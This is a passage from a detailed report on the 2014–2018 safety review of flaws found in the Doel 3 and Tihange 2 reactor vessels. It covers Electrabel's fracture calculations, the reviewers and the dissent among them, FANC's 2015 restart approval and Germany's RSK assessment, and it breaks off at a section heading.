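K_I is the force pulling the crack's faces apart, K_II and K_III are the forces sliding them in two directions, and ν describes how much steel narrows when stretched. The formula assumes that a crack stays in its own plane, but real cracks under mixed loads tend to turn. Bel V objected that this assumption could lead to underestimating the driving force, but accepted the formula after Electrabel showed that the difference was very small under the kind of stress found in a vessel wall.

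Electrabel first screened the flaws with a rough, deliberately cautious method. It merged flaws that lay close together, drew a box around each flaw or group, and treated the contents as one circular crack, as large and as tilted as the box allowed. It then calculated the largest crack that the ASME code would accept at that position during heating, cooling or a small pipe break. A flaw passed if it was less than half that size.

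| | Doel 3 | Tihange 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws or groups above half the acceptable size | 28 (0.25%) | 9 (0.3%) |
| Of these, above the full acceptable size | 5 | 0 |

FANC states that more than 99.75% passed in the two reactors. Bel V's figures support this for Doel 3 but show a share of about 99.7% for Tihange 2.

One of the inputs improved Doel 3's results, because Electrabel had decided to keep the reactor's emergency cooling water at 40°C, ten degrees warmer than in 2013.

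The rules for merging flaws had also changed in the operator's favour. In 2012 Electrabel had derived them from a two-dimensional model, which treats every crack as infinitely long. With so many more indications, those rules would have produced more and larger groups, some of them probably above the acceptable size. The new rules came from a three-dimensional model and required merging two flaws only if one raised the driving force on the other by more than 6%.

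The rule change turned likely failures into passes, so it needed close scrutiny. Bel V tested it on real groups of flaws from Doel 3. In one group of nine, the single crack that replaced the flaws had more than twice the driving force of any of them. The new method was therefore still cautious, though less so than the old one. Electrabel's internal safety department, the Service de Contrôle Physique (SCP), also had Sandia National Laboratories in the United States review the rules, according to SCP's *Report on Independent Analysis and Advice Regarding the Safety Case 2015* (2015).

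The 37 flaws and groups that failed the screening went through a detailed three-dimensional calculation that modelled each flake as a separate ellipse of its measured size. All 37 then met the code, including the five that had exceeded the acceptable size. The worst in Doel 3 reached 32% of the acceptable size. According to Bel V, one flaw in Tihange 2 remained slightly above half the acceptable size, still well within the code.

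Of the 37 failures, 35 were groups of flakes, and the screening had treated the sound steel between those flakes as if it were cracked. Electrabel's calculation put that steel back into the model. This is reasonable as long as the steel really is sound, though it may look like an easier test. As evidence that the steel was sound, Electrabel relied on the inspectors' finding that nothing connected the flakes.

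**The 11 remaining flaws.** Steel gets less tough as it cools, but its toughness never falls below a certain minimum. If the driving force on a flake stays below that minimum divided by the code's safety factor, the flake cannot start to spread, however much embrittlement has raised the steel's RTNDT.

Electrabel ran the detailed calculation on the 37 flaws that had failed the screening and on the most heavily loaded of those that had passed. The driving force was below the toughness floor on every flaw. With the safety factor included, it exceeded the floor on 11 flaws, nine in Doel 3 and two in Tihange 2. The steel's brittleness mattered only for these 11, and the RTNDT could have been at least 80°C higher before any of them failed the test. Bel V put this margin at more than 100°C in the worst case.

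This was the strongest part of the safety case. The calculation already included the VB395 shift, so even one flake would have become unacceptable only if there were a second hidden effect of about the same size. Electrabel could make this argument without explaining VB395 or proving that the vessels were different. SCP likewise named the driving forces as a main reason for its confidence in the Doel 3 case, along with studies of how much the results changed under different assumptions.

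### How far others checked the calculations

Oak Ridge repeated the screening with its own software and found four flaws that failed, compared with Electrabel's 37. The results differed mainly because Oak Ridge used the full acceptable size as its limit, while Electrabel used half that size. All four flaws failed in the case of a pipe break. Three of them passed once Oak Ridge allowed for warm prestressing, which means that steel that has carried a load while hot resists cracking better when it cools.

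On this basis, FANC puts Oak Ridge's pass rate at 99.97%. The percentages refer to the roughly 14,000 flaws and groups of flaws that remained after merging, not to the 18,000 individual flaws.

Oak Ridge checked the refined analysis much less extensively. It modelled one flaw near the cladding in detail, got results close to Electrabel's and saw no need to do the same for the others. It did not recalculate the bursting pressure or the fatigue growth, but reviewed Electrabel's work on both and found it reasonable.

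The models also assumed that heat passes through a flake as easily as through solid steel. A flake may instead act as a barrier, which would increase the temperature differences around it during a cold injection. When Bel V asked about this, Electrabel calculated the opposite extreme, in which no heat passes through the flake. The driving force rose by about 10%, which is small compared with the margins.

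Physical tests of the models used unirradiated VB395. In 2013 Electrabel bent two large samples until they broke, and both withstood much more than the model predicted. It was still unclear why the two flaked bars had broken in a partly brittle way that year, so in 2014 Electrabel pulled apart two more at 100°C, as Bel V had recommended. Both tore in a ductile way, as did four bars without flakes but with a notch cut at the same angle, including two tested at room temperature.

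Detailed calculations could not predict the remaining difference between flaked and notched bars at room temperature. Electrabel pointed to the shape of the crack fronts, which suggested that more steel ahead of the crack was under very high tension in the flaked bar than in the notched one, making a brittle break more likely. Bel V inferred from the calculations that the crack in the flaked bar was also sharper, which has the same effect. It concluded that room temperature was probably too low to expect a fully ductile break in this steel, and that the tests gave no convincing evidence that flaking had weakened it.

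### Bursting and fatigue

A vessel can also fail without any crack spreading, if the pressure is too high for the wall to withstand. The ASME code requires the calculated collapse pressure to be more than 1.5 times the design pressure, which for Doel 3 means more than 257 bar. Electrabel calculated 261 bar, 1.6% above the minimum. Tihange 2 passed by 2.9%.

These are the narrowest margins in the safety case, but they are in addition to the factor of 1.5. The pressure in normal operation is about 155 bar. The flakes account for only part of the narrowness. They lowered the collapse pressure of Doel 3 by 1.9%, and without them it would have passed by about 3.5%. No physical test came near these pressures, as the 2013 load test stopped at 177.4 bar. The result therefore depends on a model that assumes the flakes are separate. Bel V accepted the result but remarked that a low margin inspires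 less confidence with flakes than without them.

The last calculation dealt with fatigue, the slow growth of a crack under repeated loads. Each time a reactor starts up or shuts down, the pressure and temperature in the vessel change, and over decades this can lengthen a crack. According to FANC's report, Electrabel calculated that no flaw would grow by more than 3.19% in Doel 3 or 1.66% in Tihange 2 over the vessel's whole life. Bel V gives 1.2% for Tihange 2, and neither document explains the difference. The difference does not affect the verdict, because even 3.19% would add only about half a millimetre to a flaw of average size.

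Bel V nevertheless thought 3.2% growth was too much to ignore in a component that must not fail. Electrabel then removed one cautious assumption from the calculation, and the figure for the same flaw fell to 0.2%. Comparing the 2012 and 2014 inspections cannot confirm or refute growth that slow. The calculation also covers only fatigue, so it would have missed growth from other causes, such as hydrogen building up inside the flakes. FANC examined that possibility separately and ruled it out.

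## Outside reviewers, dissent and the second approval

In 2014 FANC had to judge a new safety case after its first approval had lasted less than a year. Bel V and AIB-Vinçotte had both supported that approval, and the new case involved a steel whose behaviour nobody could explain. FANC kept both as reviewers, but it changed the order of the review and engaged three outside bodies to check parts of Electrabel's argument.

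### Method first, results second

In September 2014 FANC and Bel V decided to review the new case in two steps. They would first assess the method, especially how Electrabel turned laboratory results from other steels into a toughness value for the vessels. They would examine the calculations that used the method only if they accepted it. FANC's *Doel 3 and Tihange 2 issue International Review Board Final Report* (2015) calls this process exceptional and says it was meant to give Electrabel an early verdict, leaving time to supply more evidence or try another approach.

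Settling the method first also makes it harder for an operator to pick whichever method produces a pass. But the method was not fully separated from the results, because the outside experts who judged the formula for brittleness also saw and relied on a summary of the margins Electrabel had calculated.

The first step took ten months, and Electrabel's method twice failed to win approval. The International Review Board, a panel of foreign and Belgian specialists, met for a week in November 2014 and concluded that the case was not mature enough to judge. FANC and Bel V agreed, and in December they sent Electrabel a list of requests. Electrabel then ran more tests, which included irradiating the German forging KS02. Most of the board accepted the revised method in April 2015, but at the end of May FANC refused it and demanded changes to the formula. Electrabel supplied them a month later, and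 FANC accepted the method in July.

The second step took about four months. Electrabel submitted the first versions of its safety cases on 17 July and the final versions on 28 October. Bel V published its evaluation on 5 November, Oak Ridge National Laboratory delivered its report on 11 November, and FANC's final report is dated 12 November. That left FANC little time to question Oak Ridge's finished report, although the reviewers had worked on earlier versions of the safety cases since the summer.

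### What FANC asked each outside body

| | International Review Board | Oak Ridge National Laboratory | National Scientific Expert Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Nine specialists from seven countries | A US government laboratory | Four Belgian professors |
| Who chose it | FANC, with the approval of its Scientific Council | FANC | FANC, for the 2012–2013 review |
| Main question | Is the formula for radiation damage acceptable? | Is the safety case sound, and do new calculations confirm it? | Could hydrogen from the cooling water make the flakes grow? |
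| Left out | Flaw sizes, the forces on the flaws and the verdict on the whole case | The ultrasonic inspection | Other causes of failure, and the toughness of steel at the tip of a flake |
| Period | November 2014 to August 2015 | September to November 2015 | March to September 2015 |

FANC also asked the board whether Electrabel was right to rule out hydrogen and flaking as causes of the unexpected brittleness of VB395, the rejected French forging, and the board agreed that it was. The board thought VB395 was probably an anomaly, partly because its makers had contaminated the ladle with stainless steel from an earlier melt and had given the forging an unusual heat treatment. It was less convinced by Electrabel's account of the mechanism and recommended more research.

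FANC told the board to treat the flaw sizes and the forces on the flaws as "black boxes" and accept Electrabel's figures without checking them. Yet in its report to FANC, the board named the low forces on most flaws as the most important reason for its confidence. When the forces are that low, an error in the formula for brittleness matters little, so the board's approval depended heavily on figures that someone else had to verify.

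Oak Ridge verified many of them. FANC asked it to assess every assumption except those about the inspection, and to list any mistakes, unjustified claims or thinly documented steps. Oak Ridge found none. It did say that Electrabel's assumption that the vessels would become as brittle as VB395 "has not been substantiated", but considered it very cautious.

Oak Ridge used its own software, but it based its evaluation on Electrabel's methodology for flaws that lie almost flat in the wall. It defended that methodology by noting that ASME had incorporated much of it into a code case, a published supplement to its rules. Repeating a calculation this way is a good check for numerical errors but a weaker one for mistakes in the method, which both teams would share.

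None of the three bodies had to review the ultrasonic inspection. In the first review, FANC had asked an international panel to assess the whole safety case, including the inspection. This time it relied on AIB-Vinçotte, and Bel V followed the qualification more closely than usual. The choice is hard to understand, because faulty sizing of the flaws was one of the two errors that had undone the first approval. AIB-Vinçotte had much better evidence than in 2013, but all the outside calculations used flaw sizes that no outside body had checked.

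### How independent the reviewers were

FANC said the board members were independent and had no connection to Electrabel, and it called Oak Ridge's advice fully independent. FANC's own report contains facts that complicate both descriptions.

Oak Ridge had worked for Electrabel on the first safety case. In 2012 and 2013 it calculated the probability of vessel failure to supplement the company's main analysis. FANC explained that Belgian regulators do not usually take such probabilistic calculations into account, and that Oak Ridge's 2015 review was a different kind of work. Oak Ridge was therefore not checking its own earlier results, but it was reviewing a former client and a restart that its earlier work had helped to support.

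Kim Wallin, a member of the board, worked for VTT, a Finnish research institute that carried out mechanical tests for Electrabel. The board had to interpret the results of the programme that included those tests. FANC said it had made sure that Wallin took no part in VTT's work for Electrabel. This dealt with the risk that he would review his own tests, but Electrabel was still his employer's customer.

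The professors' group had a similar link, which FANC did not comment on. One of the four professors, Rudi Denys, came from the University of Ghent, which FANC listed among the organisations that supported Electrabel's project team. FANC gave no sign that Denys worked on the project, and a university can have many unrelated contracts. A footnote like the one on Wallin would have settled whether he was involved.

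The groups also overlapped. Randy Nanstad of Oak Ridge sat on the board, and Thomas Pardoen of the Université catholique de Louvain belonged to both the board and the professors' group. FANC presented these double roles as useful, and they did help information pass between the groups, but they also mean that the three verdicts were not wholly separate.

Such ties are hard to avoid because few laboratories can irradiate and test vessel steel, and operators and regulators both need them. Nothing in the record suggests that a tie changed a finding. But FANC had chosen all the reviewers, and they worked largely from Electrabel's documents, which mattered to a foreign government that already distrusted the decision.

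The board included experts from neighbouring countries. Helmut Schulz had retired from GRS, a German reactor safety organisation, and Isabelle Delvallée-Nunio worked for IRSN, France's public institute for nuclear safety. They sat as individuals, and the board stated that its members' employers would not necessarily endorse its conclusions. The governments of Germany, the Netherlands and Luxembourg had no representative. FANC's terms of reference for the board, dated April 2014, allowed foreign safety authorities to propose members, so FANC could have included experts whom those governments trusted without breaking its own rules. Germany's environment ministry consulted its own commission instead.

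### The ninth member's dissent

In April 2015, eight of the nine board members had no major concern about Electrabel's formula, but one member, whom the board did not name, did. The board defined a major concern as one that Electrabel had to resolve before the method could be acceptable, and a minor concern as one where more work would add confidence but was not essential.

The main disagreement was about how brittle the steel was before irradiation. The forge had measured RTNDT at the end of each ring, but the steel in the flaked streaks may have been more brittle from the start. Electrabel's formula had no separate term for this. The majority agreed that the starting value might be too favourable, but called this a minor concern because the formula also included the extra damage seen in VB395. They thought that addition was probably unnecessary, so it could offset an error in the starting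 value.

The ninth member thought the lower core shell of Doel 3 might be a special case because it had a great many flaws near the inner surface, which suggested unusually strong streaking. Electrabel's reassuring test results came from a flake-free piece of the Doel 3 nozzle shell and might not apply to the worst part of the vessel.

KS02 partly supported this worry. Before irradiation, the transition temperature of its streaked steel was 47°C higher than that of its unstreaked steel. The majority did not apply this figure to the Belgian vessels because KS02 is a different grade of steel and about 770 mm thick, compared with about 200 mm for the vessel walls. Thicker forgings cool more slowly and develop stronger streaks. The board added that even if the vessels had both the KS02 and VB395 effects, a margin of about 30°C would remain.

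According to Bel V's *Quasi-laminar flaw indications in the Doel 3 and Tihange 2* (2015), Electrabel argued that other cautious assumptions already covered any extra brittleness in the streaks. Bel V found this unacceptable. Like the Belgian professors in 2013, it did not accept that caution in one part of the argument could make up for too little in another. FANC said it partly shared the ninth member's concern and told Electrabel to change the formula.

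Electrabel added 10°C for the streaks. Bel V reached the same figure by its own method. It used pieces cut from the two reactors' nozzle shells as the least and most streaked cases, estimated an effect of between 0 and 20°C, and found unpublished data that suggested about 10°C.

Other parts of the formula became less strict in the same revision.

| Part of the formula | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
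| Extra brittleness of the streaks before irradiation | No separate term | 10°C |
| Allowance for uncertainty | 36.2°C | About 27°C |
| Assumed enrichment of the streaks in copper, phosphorus and nickel | Values from the 2012 safety case | Lower values from the French code |

The smaller allowance for uncertainty cancelled almost all of the added 10°C, and the lower enrichment values reduced the result further. Bel V reported that the original formula was at least as cautious as the revised one for every core shell. Electrabel therefore did not have to repeat its flaw calculations, which had used the original formula.

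So the dissent led to corrected reasoning but not to a stricter result. Each change can be defended, because Bel V treated the VB395 damage as an upper limit, which needs no further allowance, and did not object to the French enrichment values. But the ninth member had also pointed out that the vessels contained more phosphorus than either VB395 or KS02, and the revision lowered the phosphorus concentration assumed for the streaks.

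The written dissent contains ten points, and several concern matters outside the board's remit:

- Electrabel's calculation of the forces did not appear to include stresses left in the steel by manufacture.
- Workers might have repaired surface defects in the Doel 3 shell before adding the cladding, without recording it.
- The steel between closely spaced flakes might contain cracks too small for ultrasound to detect.
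- Dense groups of flakes might disturb the flow of heat during an emergency and create uneven stresses.

Electrabel's calculation for flakes that block heat addressed the last point. The search for cracks connecting the flakes addressed part of the third point, but it could not rule out defects below the detection limit.

The board's ninth member read Electrabel's written replies and still withheld support when FANC released the board's final report on 28 August 2015. FANC considered that the revised formula had resolved the concern. The board had based its conclusions on what it knew on 24 April, two months before that revision, so neither the majority nor the dissenter assessed the final version in the report. Oak Ridge did review the final version and agreed with its margins.

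Electrabel had calculated that the forces on the flakes were low, so the majority had a strong answer to the doubts about brittleness. Its answer to the points about residual stress and undetected cracks was weaker, because either could make the forces higher than calculated. The board could not settle these two points within its remit.

### Could hydrogen from the cooling water make the flakes grow?

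The other major dissent came from outside the review. In February 2015 two professors, Walter Bogaerts of KU Leuven and Digby Macdonald of the University of California, Berkeley, publicly questioned Electrabel's claim that the flakes could grow only through fatigue. They suggested that hydrogen was still entering the vessel walls.

They argue that water corrodes the metal surface inside a reactor, which releases hydrogen atoms, and that radiation releases more of them by splitting some of the water. Hydrogen atoms are small enough to move through solid steel, so some pass into the vessel wall. When they reach a flake, they can pair up into hydrogen molecules, which are too large to travel through the steel. If this continued for years, pressure would build up inside the flake and force its edges apart. The oil industry calls this process hydrogen blistering or hydrogen-induced cracking, and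 it can destroy steel equipment.

If Bogaerts and Macdonald were right, the flakes could grow during normal operation, with almost no outside load. In an August 2015 paper with two colleagues, they wrote more cautiously that it was still unclear whether the flakes were growing, and asked for frequent inspections if the reactors restarted.

Electrabel had already rejected the idea in 2012. It calculated that the steel would absorb well below 0.1 parts per million of hydrogen in service. It also pointed to early Russian reactors, whose vessels have no stainless steel cladding to slow the hydrogen and which had shown no such cracking. If hydrogen from the water had made the flakes grow, the largest should have been near the inner surface, but they were 40 to 60 mm deep.

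FANC's Scientific Council advised an investigation on 27 February 2015, and FANC reassembled the four Belgian professors in March. FANC's *Doel 3 & Tihange 2 RPV issue* (2015) describes two workshops. Bogaerts and Macdonald attended the first, on 14 April. Bogaerts returned for the second, on 29 May, with three outside experts: Peter Scott, Liane Smith and Joris Proost. FANC and Bel V also met Bogaerts three times. Scott had previously worked for Framatome and Areva, and Areva was helping Electrabel. But Bogaerts, one of the critics, had himself recommended Scott and Smith, which makes it difficult to claim that FANC had stacked the hearing.

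The experts rejected the argument because hydrogen can leave a flake as well as enter it. Molecules inside the flake split back into atoms, which move through the steel and escape on the far side of the wall. The pressure in a flake therefore stops rising once it matches the pressure that corresponds to the hydrogen in the cooling water. Scott put that limit at about 0.35 atmospheres at 300°C and 2 atmospheres at 25°C. Peter Andresen of General Electric, whose work FANC also consulted, reached similar conclusions and added that stainless steel cladding is about 200 times less permeable to hydrogen than the vessel steel.

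This is a strong reply because it does not depend on how much hydrogen enters the wall. A faster supply would fill the flakes sooner, but to the same low pressure. The reply holds only if corrosion and radiation do not raise the effective pressure of hydrogen at the metal surface much above that of the hydrogen dissolved in the water. Scott said experiments and theory both supported this assumption, although he criticised Electrabel for treating the sources of hydrogen separately.

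The four professors had reservations at first. In September they ruled out growth of the flakes at 300°C, where the steel is tough and the pressure inside the flakes is around one bar or less. They were less sure about growth during cooling, because cold steel can hold less hydrogen, so the pressure in the flakes rises just as the steel becomes more brittle. They found that Electrabel had not yet calculated the combined effect of this pressure and an emergency injection of cold water. They also noted that no conclusive experiment was feasible under the conditions inside a vessel wall.

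Electrabel supplied the missing calculations in October. For a normal shutdown, it assumed a pressure of 100 bar inside the flakes, around a hundred times what it considered realistic, and found only a small effect on the forces. For an emergency after a small pipe break, it concluded that the two loads do not coincide, because the stress from cold water peaks after about 1,000 seconds and the hydrogen pressure only after several days.

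FANC and Bel V accepted these answers, and in its note of 6 November FANC ruled out hydrogen as a cause of growth. The note does not mention whether the four professors accepted the new calculations. FANC's conclusion is still convincing, because the limit on pressure and the difference in timing are separate reasons to expect no growth. The critics did have some influence on the outcome. They prompted calculations missing from the safety case, and FANC described its later requirement for repeat inspections as consistent with what Bogaerts had asked for.

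### Bel V's reservations and the outside critics

Bel V supported the restart but was more guarded than the outside reviewers. It called the flakes a "major deviation" from the quality required of a reactor vessel. Nuclear plants rely on several layers of protection, and the first is sound design and manufacture. No later layer can protect against a broken vessel, so the vessel's steel should be the best that industry can make. Bel V wrote that nothing could restore this first layer and that Electrabel's analysis was "in no way a substitute" for it.

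Bel V also still had doubts about the steel's response to radiation, and in its conclusion it called the brittleness of VB395 a major concern "that was not entirely resolved". FANC stated in its summary, published a week later, that all the concerns behind its requirements had been resolved satisfactorily.

The two statements can be reconciled, because Bel V thought the formula's allowance for the unexplained damage and the low forces on the flakes were enough for a decision. But FANC's summary does not mention that Bel V, its technical subsidiary, still saw an unresolved question.

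Bel V also noted that a major deviation usually calls for compensatory measures. The only one it listed was Electrabel's proposal to inspect the vessels again after the next fuel cycle. The warmer emergency cooling water at Doel 3 added no protection beyond what the flaw calculations already included.

Ilse Tweer, a materials scientist, examined FANC's final report for the European Parliament's Greens/EFA group, which had opposed the first restart. In comments published in early 2016, Tweer argued that nobody had proved the flaws dated from manufacture, because the factory's inspectors had passed the rings, and that growth in service therefore remained possible. Tweer also questioned whether VB395 and KS02 could represent the vessel steel.

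In its 2015 report, FANC wrote that all the bodies it had consulted considered flaking during manufacture by far the most likely origin of the flaws. It had closed the question in 2013, and Electrabel did no further work on it. Tweer was right that this judgement is not proof. But the factory files were not the only evidence against growth. The comparison of the 2012 and 2014 inspections also found no growth, though over a short period. Electrabel had already answered the doubt about the substitute steels by assuming that the vessels would behave like the worse of the two.

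The International Nuclear Risk Assessment Group (INRAG), a network of scientists and former regulators, took up the case after the restart and in 2018 called for Tihange 2 to be shut down. It argued that calculations could not make up for the lost quality of the steel, and that Belgium had not ruled out a vessel failure with the required certainty.

Bel V had accepted the first half of this argument three years earlier, in almost the same terms, but drew a different conclusion from it. The ASME code allows an operator to keep a flawed component in service if analysis shows that the flaws are acceptable, and AIB-Vinçotte confirmed that Electrabel had used this route. Bel V went further than the code and required Electrabel to show that nearly all the flakes carried so little force that they could not spread even in steel of the lowest toughness. It concluded that Electrabel had shown this.

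INRAG and Bel V therefore disagreed mainly about the standard a vessel must meet. The 2015 case was strong if a good analysis is enough, but Doel 3 and Tihange 2 could never have passed a standard that also required sound steel. More measurements could not have settled which standard was right, because that depends on how much risk people should accept from a component with no backup.

### The decision of November 2015

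FANC announced on 17 November 2015 that both reactors could restart. It had concluded that the vessels would remain sound until the reactors were 40 years old, and it authorised operation only until then. This matched the closing dates already set by Belgian law. Electrabel's flaw calculations assumed 38 years of operation rather than 40, which was consistent with the limit because each reactor had stood idle for more than two years.

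The main new condition required Electrabel to inspect the core shells of both vessels with the qualified ultrasonic method at the end of the next fuel cycle, and at least every three years after that. FANC also warned against applying its conclusions to other reactors with similar flaws without further study.

This approval was better founded than the one in 2013 because this time Electrabel had finished the irradiation tests and qualified the inspection method before the restart. The new condition concerned whether the flaws grew during operation, which inspectors could check only after the reactors had run.

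Tihange 2 restarted on 14 December 2015. Doel 3 followed a week later, but a leak in the non-nuclear part of the plant stopped it within days, and it returned to the grid in January 2016.

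## How Germany reviewed a decision it could not take

When FANC approved the second restart in November 2015, Germany's environment ministry had been following the case for more than three years. The ministry could ask questions and form a view, but FANC did not need its consent. The ministry relied for technical advice on the Reactor Safety Commission (RSK), a panel of 16 experts who serve unpaid and take no instructions from the government. The RSK's final opinion on the vessels, *Bewertung der Sicherheitsnachweise für die Reaktordruckbehälter der belgischen Kernkraftwerke Doel-3 / Tihange-2* (2018), dates from May of that year, when both reactors had been running again for more than two years.

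| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 25 July 2012 | FANC tells European regulators about the flaws by e-mail |
| 17 July 2013 | Germany sends FANC questions about the first approval |
| 12 January 2016 | Germany hands over 15 questions about the second approval |
| 19 February 2016 | FANC answers in writing |
| 5–6 April 2016 | German and Belgian experts meet |
| 13 April 2016 | The RSK adopts a provisional assessment |
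| 28 September 2016 | FANC answers further questions |
| 2 February 2018 | The experts meet again in Brussels |
| 23 May 2018 | The RSK adopts its final opinion |
| 9 July 2018 | The RSK publishes the opinion |

### From an e-mail to 15 questions

Alongside its e-mail, FANC filed a notice with the international system through which regulators report such findings to each other.

Germany looked first at its own reactors. According to a paper of the Bundestag, the federal parliament, the reactor safety organisation GRS had a preliminary statement ready by 9 August, and a survey of the state regulators that month collected details of who had made the German vessels. On 23 August the ministry asked the RSK whether German vessels might have the same flaws, and the RSK gave its opinion in January 2013.

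Foreign experts had some influence on the Belgian review while it was still open. In FANC's working groups, they doubted that the ASME code's method could simply be applied to so many cracks, since its rules for grouping flaws cover only a few. According to BMUB, FANC took up this concern, which led to the screening of individual flaws and to extra experiments. FANC did not follow some experts' advice to examine the cladding separately for cracks.

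Germany's written questions came too late to have that kind of influence. The RSK's materials committee returned to the case 11 days after the first approval, and its questions reached FANC in July 2013, when both reactors were already running. FANC answered most of them orally at a workshop in August. In the second round, the ministry planned to have experts study the published documents if FANC approved a restart. The committee drew up its 15 questions on 16 and 17 December 2015, just after Tihange 2 restarted.

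### Answers without the documents behind them

In December 2015 the materials committee found FANC's reasoning coherent and plausible as a whole. The committee could not assess some parts because FANC had relied on unpublished results.

The same difficulty arose when Belgian experts answered questions in Brussels in January 2016. Electrabel had used a formula from the French manufacturer Creusot Forge, based on more than 100 forgings, to estimate how far impurities had collected in the streaks. The German experts thought the result plausible but had seen neither the formula nor its data. They also asked about French reactors in which the streaks seemed to have made radiation damage worse than expected. Electrabel knew of those findings but said the details were not available to it, an answer the German experts called unsatisfactory.

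The German reviewers still found a contradiction using published documents. The Belgian side said that, before irradiation, the reference temperatures of streaked and unstreaked steel always differed by less than 10°C when measured with the same type of test sample. The Germans replied that Electrabel's 2015 safety case listed differences of about 20 to 25°C.

The Germans raised a question of principle, asking whether analysis could make up for a vessel's unacceptable manufacturing quality. The Belgian side said it could, if the operator demonstrated sufficient margins. BMUB commented that this contradicted its understanding of how to assess nuclear safety. On this point the ministry's view was close to that of the critics in INRAG, but the ministry had no say over which standard Belgium applied.

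FANC's written answers in February did not remove the doubts. On 17 March the materials committee concluded that it could not at that point confirm that the safety demonstration was sound.

### "Not confirmed" and "unsafe"

The two countries' ministers had agreed in February to set up a working group on nuclear safety, and its experts met on 5 and 6 April. FANC, Bel V and AIB-Vinçotte explained individual steps of the analysis in more detail. Both sides largely agreed on where the uncertainties lay and that tests had validated the methods only to a limited extent. They disagreed about how much this weakened the safety case. FANC announced further experiments.

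The meeting narrowed the German doubts to accidents. In its provisional assessment of 13 April, the RSK saw no reason to expect the vessel walls to fail under normal operating loads. For accidents, such as an injection of cold emergency water, it had no concrete evidence that the safety margins were exhausted, but it could not confirm that they were reliably maintained. It asked for more proof from experiments and calculations. A week later, Germany's environment minister cited the assessment when she asked Belgium to take the reactors offline temporarily.

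The margins are the safety factors in the ASME code. For an accident, the calculated force on a flake multiplied by √2, or about 1.4, must stay below the toughness of the steel. In normal operation the factor is √10, or about 3.2. The RSK had not found a shortfall, and even a proven one would not have meant that the vessel would break, because a flake could fall short of the factor for accidents and still not spread.

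When the RSK described the margins as "not confirmed" in April 2016, it was judging the evidence, not claiming that the vessels were unsafe. It had not seen some of the proof, and some had never been produced. Where the RSK's doubt came only from missing documents, it was little reason to think the steel was unsound. But the Belgian experts had also acknowledged that the methods had limited experimental support, which missing documents could not explain.

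FANC had required Electrabel to demonstrate safety "with certainty", so an unproven safety margin counted against a restart even without any sign of danger. The German finding was therefore more serious than the phrase "no concrete evidence" suggests. But it did not show that FANC had broken its own rule, because FANC had seen material that the RSK had not.

### Four open points

After the April meeting, German experts described their remaining doubts in the paper *Offene Fragen zum Integritätsnachweis der Reaktordruckbehälter der Kernkraftwerke Doel-3 und Tihange-2*. The doubts concerned the behaviour of closely spaced cracks, how emergency water cools the vessel, stresses under the cladding, and the calculation of the pressure the vessel could bear.

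Working through them took almost two years. FANC asked for details in May 2016, received them in June and replied in September. The RSK then deliberated until May 2017 and decided that it needed another meeting. Wolfgang Cloosters, a senior nuclear safety official at the German ministry, told the Dutch regulator in *Resolution endorsed by the Dutch Parliament regarding Belgian NPPs* (2017) that Germany and Belgium had agreed on one at the first session of their joint nuclear commission. The Brussels Times reported that the commission met in Bonn at Germany's request. The experts met in February 2018.

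Electrabel had assumed that emergency cooling water would chill the vessel wall evenly all the way round, but the water may run down the wall in cold stripes beneath the inlets. German experts pointed to tests and calculations in which such stripes put more load on some cracks near the surface than uniform cooling did.

Germany first asked about cold stripes in 2013, and FANC referred to Electrabel studies without releasing their detailed results. In 2018, Bel V and the operator's representatives confirmed that both plants matched the standard design of the American manufacturer Westinghouse in the relevant respects. An international research programme had already shown, in results published in 1993, that even cooling was a justified assumption for that design. The RSK closed the question on this basis, almost five years after Germany had raised it.

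When builders weld a steel lining, or cladding, onto a reactor vessel, the metal shrinks as it cools and leaves tension in the steel beneath. The materials testing institute at the University of Stuttgart (MPA) had measured up to 200 megapascals of tension in original vessel parts, even after heat treatment meant to relieve it. Electrabel had not included this tension in its flaw calculations. The ninth member of FANC's International Review Board had raised the same objection in 2015.

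For the 2018 meeting, the Belgian side calculated the effect of 100 megapascals of tension throughout the first 25 millimetres of steel. The two worst-placed flakes remained acceptable by a wide margin. The assumed tension was half the highest value from Stuttgart, but it extended much deeper than the few millimetres where the Belgian experts expected tension. The RSK, which had asked for "moderate" stresses, accepted the result.

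Electrabel had calculated the pressure at which the vessel would collapse, and Doel 3 had passed by only 1.6%. German experts objected that the ASME method was meant for parts without cracks and overestimated how far a cracked part could stretch. In pull tests, bars with tilted flakes had stretched less and carried less load. The Belgian side had confirmed in January 2016 that it had not done a separate fracture analysis for this case.

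In an analysis supplied in 2018, engineers modelled a representative cluster of flakes in three dimensions at 1.5 times the design pressure. The steel around the flakes deformed only to a limited extent, and no band of permanently stretched metal connected one flake to the next. The RSK concluded that both vessels had the required safety factor of 1.5.

The remaining point concerned crack fields, which are groups of flakes so close together that each affects the stress on its neighbours. The streaks in the surrounding steel also make it stronger in some directions than in others. Electrabel's screening treated each group as a single crack in uniform steel. German experts wanted experiments showing that this was cautious under emergency loads, which pull the wall in several directions at once.

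Part of this doubt disappeared in 2018. A flake can hide a smaller one from ultrasound, so the Belgian side calculated the worst case, in which two equally large flakes lie one behind the other near the inner surface. The hidden flake raised the force by just under 5%. The RSK also accepted that undetected cracks joining flakes at different depths were very unlikely.

### Why two bending tests were not enough

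Electrabel's evidence on how large groups of flakes interact came mainly from its two bending tests of VB395, in which both samples carried more load than the model predicted. The RSK replied that this was bound to happen, because Electrabel had based the prediction on a very low toughness that 99 out of 100 samples of such steel would exceed.

The Belgian side replied that its model matched the measured loads only if the samples were assumed to be tougher than average, which suggested the model was conservative. The RSK was not persuaded, because the toughness of brittle steel varies widely from sample to sample and two samples might have been tough ones. The tests had also put a high load on only one crack, tilted by about 32°, whereas the flakes in the vessels were tilted by no more than 16°.

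There was also a dispute about the formula that combines the forces pulling a crack open with those making its faces slide. Tractebel, the engineering company that presented the method, treated steel as equally resistant to both. A German guideline recommends assuming that resistance to sliding in the crack's own plane is only 87% of resistance to opening. Even if a flake were loaded only by such sliding forces, the stricter assumption would raise the calculated force by only about 15%.

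The RSK mainly objected that no established formula covered a crack surrounded by others. In its view, the calculations had gone beyond scientifically proven methods. The low forces that Electrabel calculated for the flakes do not fully answer this objection, because Electrabel used the same methods to calculate them.

For all but 11 of the flakes, the method would have to understate the force by a factor of more than 1.4 before the flake could spread in an accident, even in steel of the lowest toughness. The experts had discussed much smaller corrections of 5% for a hidden flake, 10% for a flake that blocks heat and at most about 15% for sliding. But nobody had measured the effect of a whole crack field under an emergency load, so the RSK wanted experiments.

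### The joint experiments

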